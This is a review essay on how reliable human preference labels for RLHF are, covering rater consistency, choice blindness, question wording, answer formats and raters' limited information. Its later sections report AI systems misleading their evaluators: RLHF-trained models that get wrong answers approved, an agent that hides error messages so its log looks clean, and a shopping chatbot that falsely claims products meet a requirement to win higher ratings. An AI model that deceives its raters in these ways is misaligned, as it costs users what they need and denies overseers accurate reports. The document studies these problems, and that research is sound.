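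The researchers ran a related test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI model. Nobody in it rated the same request twice, so they compared seven pairs of similar requests. In their judgement, three of these pairs asked for the same thing in different words. Across the three, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart, but the pairs behaved quite differently:

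| Subject of the two requests | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their rating a lot, but some raised it and others lowered it, and the average hardly changed. For the reactor, one person went from 100 to 0, and the average fell by 15 points. If the wording caused that fall, the shift is systematic, and collecting ratings from more people would not remove it.

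The evidence for such a shift is weak, however, because it comes from one pair of requests, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. A rater could reasonably think that rapidly increasing a reactor's reactivity while ignoring alarms is worse than maximising its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Without exact repeats, we also can't tell how many of the changes on the app pair came from the wording and how many would have occurred if people had rated the same sentence twice.

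### Choices that raters fail to recognise

Researchers can also test a preference by replacing someone's choice and seeing whether they notice. When Johansson and colleagues secretly swapped the face a person had chosen for the rejected one, people noticed at the time in only 13% of trials. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the method to preference labels. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI answers side by side and picked the better one in each pair. On the next page, they saw the answer they had picked and had to justify their choice. On four trials per person, this page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

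One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose the answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The justification page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu connects these results with the view that people construct preferences while answering. They are weaker evidence for that view than they appear to be, because the swap came after the choice. Participants had already chosen with both texts in view, and ordinary labelling records that choice. The justification page showed only one text, without an A or B label, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred to notice the swap. Missing it shows that they remembered or monitored their choice poorly, not that the choice was arbitrary or the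 label wrong. For example, a teacher can pick the better of two essays for a good reason and soon forget which one it was.

The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference labels. Some participants also knew more than they reported during the task. In some undetected swaps, their justification matched the content of the answer they had originally chosen. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who objected to none of the swaps during the task but described them afterwards.

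The pairs may also have been hard to remember. Participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference data, only 56.1% of the time, which is not far above guessing and suggests that many of the pairs were close calls.

The experiment casts doubt on the common-sense check of having raters explain their labels. When participants didn't notice a swap, their justifications were about as long as their ordinary ones and took about as much time to write. If people can give a plausible reason for an answer they have just rejected, a plausible reason is poor evidence that they thought carefully about the label.

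A swap might also change what someone prefers afterwards. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapped faces influenced people's later choices. To find out whether the same happens with AI answers, researchers could have raters judge each pair again after the swap. (Wu also flipped labels at random to see how reward models respond, but that tests the models and not the raters.)

### What repetition cannot reveal

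Answers are most stable when one option is better in most ways and people broadly agree. They change most on close calls, either because serious considerations conflict, as with the kidney patients, or because there is little to judge, as with the greeting. The subject matters less than one might expect. Answers to life-and-death decisions were 99% stable when one patient had a much stronger claim, while one rater gave very different scores to the same correct answer about geocaching.

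Developers often need labels for pairs on which raters' choices are less stable. When a good language model writes two answers to the same question, both are likely to be competent, and the rater has to weigh something like warmth against brevity. Raters can be expected to change some of their answers on such pairs when asked again, even when they are careful.

High agreement shows only that the same conditions produce the same answer. A rater who cannot check the safe dose of a painkiller for a child may choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one each time she is asked. Her test-retest agreement would then be perfect, even though every label favours the dangerous answer. Other raters who lack the same information may well agree with her.

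Suppose a rater relies on the wrong dose in the first session, then looks it up before the second and changes her answer. She agrees less with her earlier answers because her judgement has improved, and a developer who filters out inconsistent raters might discard her labels. Asking the same question again cannot expose the original mistake unless researchers also change the conditions, for instance by giving her the correct dose.

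## How do the question, the instructions and the answer format change labels?

When labels change after a developer rewords the question, the raters may have changed their minds about what matters, or they may value the same things but think the new question is about something else. With chatbot answers it is hard to tell which, because nobody knows in advance what each rater values. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by using a driving game. They taught participants exactly what each event in the game was worth, so everyone started with the same values, and then varied how they prepared people for the comparisons and how they asked for a preference.

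### One set of values, two opposite labels

In the game, a delivery vehicle moves across a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, while hitting a sheep loses 50 and ends the round. Each ordinary move subtracts 1 point, and each coin adds 1. After some practice, participants chose the path they preferred from pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

In a simplified version, a coin disappears once the vehicle collects it. The vehicle starts five steps from the goal. On path A, it collects three coins while moving three steps away from the goal. On path B, it moves three steps closer and collects nothing.

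One way to compare the paths is by *partial return*, the total reward earned along the path. Another is by *regret*, the amount the path loses compared with the best possible driving:

regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best total from the path's end)

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 3 − 3 = 0 | −3 |
| Best total from the start | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
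| Best total from the path's end | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (0 + 42) = 3 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

A is 3 points better by partial return, and B is 3 points better by regret. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that people who count points will choose A about 95% of the time and people who judge the driving will choose B just as often, even though both groups agree on what coins, moves and the goal are worth.

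RLHF algorithms usually assume that people compare partial returns. If a participant picks B because it shows better driving, such an algorithm infers that the three moves on B were themselves worth more than the three moves and three coins on A. The label is sincere, but the algorithm learns the wrong thing from it. One remedy is to build a better model of how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the reverse, which was to get people to choose in the way the algorithm assumes. (Whether developers should steer raters like this is a separate question from whether they can.)

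### Showing, training and rewording

In one experiment, the researchers showed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling participants to use the number. In another, participants learned to calculate either partial return or regret, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named that quantity, such as which path had the highest "score so far". Other participants had the same training but then judged paths in a new game about a spaceship.

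The smallest intervention changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the question meant to encourage regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule.

| Intervention | Intended rule | Control group | With intervention |
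|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question reworded | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question reworded | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

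Developers could not display these numbers in practice, because they would already need to know the rewards they are trying to learn. But the result suggests that people readily use whatever figure they are shown.

Training worked even when people doubted the rule. After the first training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed that the path favoured by their rule was better, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, yet three-quarters of the choices in the partial-return group matched the rule. Some of those labels probably reflect obedience to an instruction rather than the participant's own view.

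Training people to use regret had no effect on their choices in the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from learning a difficult calculation and then a second game. Participants trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 means very difficult), although 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. They were also less confident that they could judge the quantity they were trained on (4.6 against 6.0, where 7 means very good). Reluctance does not explain the failure, because they agreed with their rule more than the partial-return group agreed with theirs. Another likely reason, which the researchers also mention, is that untrained people already matched regret on 73% of choices, leaving less room for improvement.

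Rewording the question moved choices towards partial return by about ten percentage points. That is a large effect for a change of a few words, but each group had only nine people. The researchers had excluded 33 of the 60 participants for failing a comprehension test or appearing inattentive. Their significance tests also compare individual choices, over 400 per group, though choices by the same person are not independent. Two or three unusual participants could account for much of the difference.

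The researchers also reworded the question in a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit. A good decision can lead to a bad result by chance in this version, so they added a third quantity, the change in expected return, which takes into account where the vehicle ends up. Neither new question significantly moved choices towards its intended rule. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to bring out the change in expected return but significantly shifted choices towards regret. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the original game by a vote among themselves, and the regret wording had failed there too. Even experts in these models can't reliably predict how a question will affect people's choices.

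They then learned a reward function from the labels and tested how well a simulated driver performed with it. The reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question in the original game. Even the regret wording did so, though it had barely changed the labels, so the gain is hard to interpret. Training on partial return made the labels fit the rule but still produced poor driving. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of pairs in which one path reaches the goal early. Adding 50 artificial labels for such pairs improved the results.

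In the original game, the labels that fitted each rule best came from the group that the researchers had steered towards that rule. If the interventions had only taught people the scoring system better, labels from the best-taught group should have fitted both rules best.

In the game, participants' values were about as fixed as an experimenter can make them, but their labels still depended on how they were asked. So when rewording changes the labels, that doesn't show that raters lacked stable values, because they may have used the same values to answer a different question.

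Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears when the feedback concerns a single answer, as it does in most RLHF for language models. The difference would matter for an AI agent that works through a long task. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was a poor decision. A rater who reviews an agent's work and sees only the question "Which is better?" has to decide whether a lucky success counts as better.

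### Scores against choices

Scores for single answers and choices between two answers can both be used to rank answers, but they can disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), human raters scored individual answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on a scale of 1 to 7. Raters also compared the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. If A scored 5 and B scored 4, the researchers counted this as a preference for A. The preferences derived from scores matched the direct comparisons in only 41% of 500 cases.

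These mismatches resemble the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with gambles, but most are milder. In 45% of comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Ties are common when people score answers separately on a short scale, particularly here, where about 80% of scores were above 4. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14% of comparisons, about a third of those in which both gave a winner.

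Some of this would have happened without any change of format, because raters also disagree with each other. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one rater's choice matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The result was 62.7%. Applying the same half credit to the comparison between formats gives

40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%

So scores and choices agreed about as well as one rater's choices agreed with those of other raters. The match is only rough, because the first figure compares a single person with a majority, but the format can't explain all of the reported disagreement.

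It is also unclear whether the answer format pushes labels in a consistent direction. Bansal and colleagues describe raters who gave denser answers higher scores but put accuracy first when choosing between two answers. Yet in an example that includes the raters' own explanations, those who chose between two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the answers marked the denser one down.

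The format had a clearer effect on which trained model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than people. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each prompt, and people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's won 39.2%, compared with 33.9% for randomly selected Alpaca answers. When they judged by scoring, the gains over random selection were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, so the advantage of training on choices disappeared. With 553 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by roughly four points either way, so the evidence is only suggestive. But a developer who tested only with pairwise choices might conclude that choices make better training data,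 when their advantage depended on the test format.

A forced choice between two answers also hides how contested the comparison is. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of a user who asks which season is best and gets the answers "Fall" and "Autumn". A rater who has to pick one must label it as better, even though both answers mean the same thing.

Padmakumar and colleagues had three annotators imagine ten people comparing the two answers and estimate how many of the ten would pick each one. They report that this gave more reliable results than asking for the annotators' own preferences. It also measures something different, because annotators are predicting other people's choices and may be wrong about them. An annotator who prefers A can still answer that only two people in ten would agree.

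On 150 pairs, they compared these estimates with the predictions of a reward model trained on ordinary binary labels. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer but 0.57 for prompts with several acceptable ones. They then retrained the model with a margin that depends on how one-sided a vote is:

margin = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

With ten votes, a 7–3 split gives a margin of 0.4 and a unanimous vote gives 1. The loss subtracts this margin from the score gap, which pushes the model to separate unanimous pairs further than contested ones. This raised the correlation on prompts with several acceptable answers to 0.63. The votes came from a language model because collecting ten human labels per pair was too expensive, so the experiment does not test how much human votes would help.

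Even the arrangement of buttons on a screen can influence labels, according to earlier evidence cited in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023). The paper's title refers to the effect that the method of collecting labels has on the labels and on models trained on them. In its experiments, people labeled tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and the collection method affected model performance. These labels were classifications, not preferences between AI answers, but RLHF raters work with similar screens.

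Some details of layout have no visible effect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) checked whether item order affected importance ratings in a survey that had listed its items in random order. An item's position changed its average rating by at most 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the overall effect was not significant.

### What people say they want and what they reward

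That study is mainly about a larger change in the question, from asking people what they want from an AI model in general to having them rate particular answers. Participants in the PRISM dataset first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, and then scored answers that up to four models had given to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings and scores for 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

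Length was the feature most strongly associated with high scores, although the survey had not asked about it. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the model and other features. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.1 points per standard deviation, and cautious phrasing made almost no difference, even though participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

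Chen and colleagues tested whether people know what they want by building a text measure for each quality in the survey. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words, and for safety they counted phrases of caution. People who cared more about a quality did not reward high scores on its measure noticeably more. The average link was 0.08 rating points, too small to distinguish from zero.

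The researchers then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote each answer. The link rose to 0.93 and was clearly above zero. People who prioritised factuality tended to favour answers from models that others considered factual, although they could not see those opinions. Much of the apparent gap between what people say they value and what they choose therefore depends on how the analyst measures the quality. An answer full of names and dates can still be inaccurate, so a rater who values accuracy has no reason to favour it for those details.

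The second measure has weaknesses too. People's opinions of the 21 models on different qualities were closely correlated (0.92 on average), so a model that people considered factual usually also seemed helpful and creative. When the researchers removed the effect of this general impression of quality, the link between priorities and scores weakened but did not disappear.

Specific requests were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but the effect was modest. Those whose comments in other conversations favoured brevity by one standard deviation more than average had a length weight about 0.8 points below the overall 5.6, so they still tended to score longer answers higher. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers' text-matching rules caught only about a fifth of requests for shorter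 answers.

A preference for longer answers is not necessarily a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. The preference also doesn't appear in every dataset. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in average length between chosen and rejected answers. PRISM also dates from late 2023, and nobody randomly assigned participants to state priorities or score answers, so the comparison can't show that the form of the question caused the difference.

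Naming a quality for raters to judge does not determine which features of an answer they will reward. Participants in PRISM perceived longer answers as more factual and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. If a developer asks for the more helpful answer, some labels may in effect reward bullet points, and the raters' explanations may not reveal it. The reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices closely followed the qualities they had perceived and had little connection with measurable features of the text.

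### How much room do written principles leave?

Developers try to narrow raters' freedom to judge by telling them what counts as good. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how much freedom remains. It compares raters to judges, who apply abstract rules to particular cases and must decide what to do when the rules are vague or conflict. It uses the term *alignment discretion* for the freedom raters have to decide which behaviour is better under the stated goals and principles.

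Suppose a user writes that they feel tired and are having trouble coping. One answer sends them to a doctor at once, and the other asks about their sleep and offers advice. A principle to refer people to experts favours the first, while a principle to give useful help may favour the second. A rater who has to follow both principles must decide which takes priority, and the label does not record that decision.

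The paper develops measures of how much discretion annotators have, how they rank principles and how often they arbitrarily violate those principles. It applies these measures to two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and concludes that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

A label that contradicts a principle breaks the rules only if the rater was supposed to follow that principle. If the developer wanted the rater's own opinion, the label may be a good answer. The results are more troubling for anyone who treats the datasets as a record of agreed principles, because individual raters partly determined how those principles were ranked.

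More detailed instructions would reduce this discretion, but they would also move decisions from the rater to whoever writes the instructions. In the presentation example, a rule to favour short answers could lead most raters to choose the brisk reply without changing anyone's opinion of it. Raters would probably also agree more often because they were following the same rule, and this might be mistaken for clearer evidence of what people prefer.

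### RLHF as partly a survey

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF combines two older practices, survey research and content moderation. It elicits people's judgements, filters them and merges them into a single signal, as survey research does, and it determines which outputs a model may produce, as content moderation does. They focus on two stages, selecting raters and instructing them.

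Judged as a survey, they find, RLHF falls short of established standards in several ways. One is construct validity, meaning whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. A question about which answer is more "helpful" can fail this test, since raters interpret the word differently. Another is the definition of the population. A survey of voters specifies which voters it represents, whereas a set of preference labels may come from whoever passed a vendor's screening. They also criticise how developers combine and interpret the answers. (Survey researchers have methods for checking such things, which developers could borrow.)

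Excluding people who preferred to hit a sheep was reasonable in the driving game, because the rules made that the worst possible result. Chatbot answers seldom come with such rules. If a developer keeps only raters who agree with its staff about which answers are too blunt or too cautious, the remaining labels will show strong agreement partly because the developer removed the people who disagreed.

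D'Alonzo and colleagues find that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge disagreements, so the resulting preferences are "neither free-form nor pluralistic". Writing from the perspective of content moderation, they worry that these value judgements become embedded deep in the system, where outsiders struggle to examine them. A rule that reaches a model through thousands of labels is harder to find than a platform's moderation rule, which can be written down and challenged.

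Their evidence comes from a critical reading of OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017. This is a good basis for their conclusion that disclosure is inadequate, but a weaker one for claims about how developers in general collect labels, since one company's public documents may leave out careful work done internally. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also describe RLHF judgements as "survey measurements rather than observations of stable underlying preferences", but this is not independent support, because Booth co-wrote both papers.

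The comparison with surveys also has a limit, because raters are often in the position of survey respondents and content moderators at once. Telling survey respondents what to answer ruins the poll, but moderators are supposed to follow a written policy rather than their own taste. If raters are asked to apply a company's policy, their labels should change when the policy changes, and those labels should not be used as evidence of what people in general prefer. The same change is a measurement problem if the task is to find out what people prefer.

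## What changes when raters have more time, information or help?

In the earlier example, the rater looks up the safe dose of a child's painkiller and switches from the confident wrong answer to the cautious correct one. Her label reverses even though she wanted the child to be safe all along.

Her judgement combines what she believes with what she values:

appeal of an answer = sum over possible situations of (how likely she thinks the situation is × how good the answer would be in it)

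Looking up the dose changed the likelihoods. If she had decided instead that a chatbot should leave doses to a pharmacist, the second factor would have changed. The label would be the same in both cases.

The difference between a change in belief and a change in values matters when a developer has to decide whether the new label is an improvement. If only the rater's belief about a dose has changed, and it is now closer to the facts, the new label serves her own goal better than the old one did. A reference book can confirm the dose, but it can't settle a change in values. Whether an informed judgement should always replace a first impression is a further, normative question. Extra information can also change beliefs and values at once. A note that one answer sounds overconfident may tell the rater something she had missed, and also lead her to give overconfidence more weight than she otherwise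 would have.

To show that labels have improved, researchers need a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the same raters. Some studies have a good one, but others can show only that the labels changed.

### Confident wording and short deadlines

Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether raters mistake confidence for accuracy. The researchers instructed language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles, including an authoritative and persuasive one and a cautious and uncertain one. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions then marked errors in the texts. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

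The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

By this standard, many of the crowdworkers' judgements were mistaken, not just different. But the people who set the standard were also testing a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

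A separate group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of texts. Refusals to answer lowered these scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less, but the raters may not have noticed the errors. Annotators also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a feature that is measured badly tends to look less important than it is. So we can't tell from these scores how much the raters would have valued accuracy if they had known which claims were false.

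In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model also supplied an argument for its answer. Other evaluators, all experienced Python programmers, had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests for it.

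The standard for correctness was much firmer here. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answers to the reading questions, and each program had to pass a full set of tests, 34 on average. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, before and after RLHF.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
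| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often. In the first reading set-up, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. They also had a financial reason to be right, since the reading task paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

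Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment doesn't show how much an extra minute improves accuracy. The people who set the answer key had unlimited time, but the key also combined several people's answers, which improves accuracy by itself. A direct test would randomly assign groups to spend three, ten or thirty minutes on the same outputs.

### A disputed replication

The claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original code and found that it drastically shortened the reading passages during training. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so its scores could reflect how convincing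 an argument sounded but not whether the passage supported it.

They reran the training for one of the reading set-ups with full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They attribute the earlier failure entirely to the missing text, but the change of model, or of the way they prompted it, must have mattered too. In a control run that kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but unlike the original model, the newer one did not learn to raise its reward at the expense of accuracy.

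The original researchers defend their design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that cutting long inputs is common.

Chandna and colleagues' critique is about how often normal training would produce such misleading outputs. They did not repeat the human study, and their critique does not undermine its finding that people on a deadline accepted many wrong outputs. Even before RLHF, evaluators approved more than 40% of the wrong reading answers. But the exact rates apply only to these models, and a model that had seen the whole passage might have made errors that were easier or harder to spot.

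The reply largely equates a lack of time with a lack of access. Both can have the same effect on a label, since a rater who has no time to read a passage can't use it. But they need different remedies, because another half-hour helps only if the rater has the passage on screen.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what an AI system did, such as users who rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it read. In the paper's model, the rater sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses according to the expected value under that belief. This is the formula from the start of this section, with a Bradley-Terry choice as the last step.

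In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages by redirecting them away from the log. A clean log could mean that the agent left the computer untouched, or that an installation failed and the agent hid the evidence. To see how this reverses a label, suppose the rater values an untouched computer at 0, a failed installation with a visible error at −2, and one with a hidden error at −3, since she will have to find the fault later. When she sees a clean log, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure.

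| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Installation failed, error visible | Installation failed, error hidden |
| True value to the rater | −2 | −3 |
| What she sees | An error message | A clean log |
| Value she expects | −2 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6 |

If she knew what had happened, A would lead by 1 and she would choose it 73% of the time. With only the logs, she sees B ahead by 1.4 and chooses B 80% of the time. Her values are the same in both cases. She would favour A only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two in three. A thousand other raters with the same logs and the same trust in the agent would make the same mistake.

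Lang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, standard RLHF favours whatever looks best to the rater, even with unlimited comparisons. When that differs from what is best, the system inflates its apparent performance, sacrifices actual performance to make a good impression, or does both. For instance, an agent might overwhelm the user with detailed logs.

The analysis assigns a value to each outcome, so the label given with full visibility is better by definition. This simplifies the argument, but the analysis can't be used to estimate how often raters of commercial systems miss something important.

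A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this recovers the raters' values in some cases but not others. In the example, the developer can learn only the average value, −0.6, from labels on clean logs. Values of 0 for an untouched computer and −3 for a hidden failure produce that average, but so do values of −1 and 1, which would make a hidden failure a good result. Unless other comparisons separate the two situations, the developer can't tell which pair is right. Showing the rater the full command history would be simpler, if she has the time and skill to read it.

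### Ratings before and after the consequences

Some relevant facts do not exist yet when the rater decides. A customer rating shopping advice they have just received has to predict how the product will turn out, and the advice shapes that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a chatbot can therefore earn high ratings by raising false hopes.

The experiment involved 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. Participants asked a chatbot about the features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

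Half the participants used a chatbot trained on feedback given immediately after the conversation, and the other half used one trained on hindsight feedback, which is given after a simulated outcome. "True utility" in the table is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $800 when the cheapest suitable product is $600 scores 0.75.

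| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were, on average, worse off than if they had bought nothing. A developer who collected only the first rating would still have found it as good as the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback. Immediate ratings of the immediate-feedback chatbot did not correlate significantly with true utility, while those of the hindsight chatbot did. In one training example, the immediate-feedback model claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The hindsight model correctly said that none of the products had it.

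This is the clearest case so far of a change in knowledge. The experimenters assigned the requirement and kept it fixed, so the drop of more than a point is unlikely to reflect a new view of what a television should do. The second question differed slightly from the first because it asked for an evaluation in light of the outcome. But participants with the other chatbot answered the same second question and hardly changed their ratings, so the question alone did not cause the drop.

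The later ratings are also better by an external standard, which was whether people got what they had been told to buy at a reasonable price. That standard is easy to apply in a pretend shop. Elsewhere, good advice can turn out badly by chance, as good driving could in the game with tunnels. Hindsight feedback works best where good advice reliably leads to good results, as it did in the shop because the product features were fixed.

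People gave the ratings in the table, but a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, produced the labels that trained the chatbots. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better conversation. The study therefore gives direct evidence about how people's ratings change once they know the outcome, but only indirect evidence about what would happen if human raters provided the training labels in hindsight.

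Developers can rarely wait for real consequences, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. They argue that the simulation can help even when it is inaccurate, as long as it does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A simulator that is wrong about televisions will still cause some wrong labels. But the chatbot can't improve the simulated television by exaggerating, so training rewards exaggeration less.

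### What raters expect from the system

A rater may see everything and still have to guess what the system will do next. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Arriving by the short road is worth 10, arriving by the long one is worth 6, and going over the edge is worth −90. If the car falls with probability q, the cliff road is worth

10 × (1 − q) − 90 × q = 10 − 100q

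which beats 6 only if q is below 4%. A rater who expects one fall in a hundred trips prefers the cliff road, and one who expects ten prefers the inland road, though they agree on the value of time and of staying alive.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) build this into a model of preference labels in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. The regret rule in the delivery game compared each path with the best possible driving. Their model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but compares each path with the driving the rater expects. A path's score is how much better its actions are than what she thinks the system would normally do in the same place.

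They define the ideal belief as one whose labels would produce the best system that training can achieve with the available pairs. For a system with limited abilities, that usually isn't the belief that it will drive perfectly. They also prove a limit on the harm from a wrong belief. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, then

loss in the trained system's expected total reward ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

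where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20. This is a worst case, and the actual loss is zero if the mistake is too small to change which action she prefers. The proof also assumes error-free labels and a system that obeys all of them.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often a simulated rater believed it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from a rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who believed it never did. Accurate beliefs gave the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. At the remaining level, 10%, a rater who wrongly believed the agent never moved at random did better than an accurate one (3.1 against 1.5).

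The evidence from people is weaker. Participants compared pairs of driving-simulator videos, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the difference was small. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is the more cautious of the two more often than the one who saw good driving, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and used only the answers in which they reported extremely high confidence.

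It is also uncertain whether a change in belief caused the difference. The crash video lowered people's opinion of the car's abilities, judging by GPT-4's scoring of their written comments. But watching a crash can also make safety more prominent, and a rater might then give it more weight even if she thinks the car now drives very well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show everyone the same crash and tell half of them that it involved a different car with different software. If belief about the car causes the effect, those people should be less cautious than the rest.

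It is also unknown whether the cautious labels were better. That depends on how well a car trained on them would drive, and the human study included no such car. In the simulation, the researchers could measure the reward that each set of labels produced. They recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, which seems sensible where developers have evidence about those limits. A frightening video chosen for its effect would also change labels, but it wouldn't necessarily make raters' beliefs more accurate.

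### Critiques from an AI

Developers can also give raters an AI assistant. Wen and colleagues list several forms of help that researchers have explored: breaking a task into parts, generating tests for a program, having models debate each other, and writing critiques that point out errors in an answer. A critique of run B in the installation example might read, "The agent redirected the error messages, so the log could look clean even if something failed." The rater can confirm this by checking the command. She then raises her estimate of the chance of a hidden failure from 20% to nearly 100% and prefers run A.

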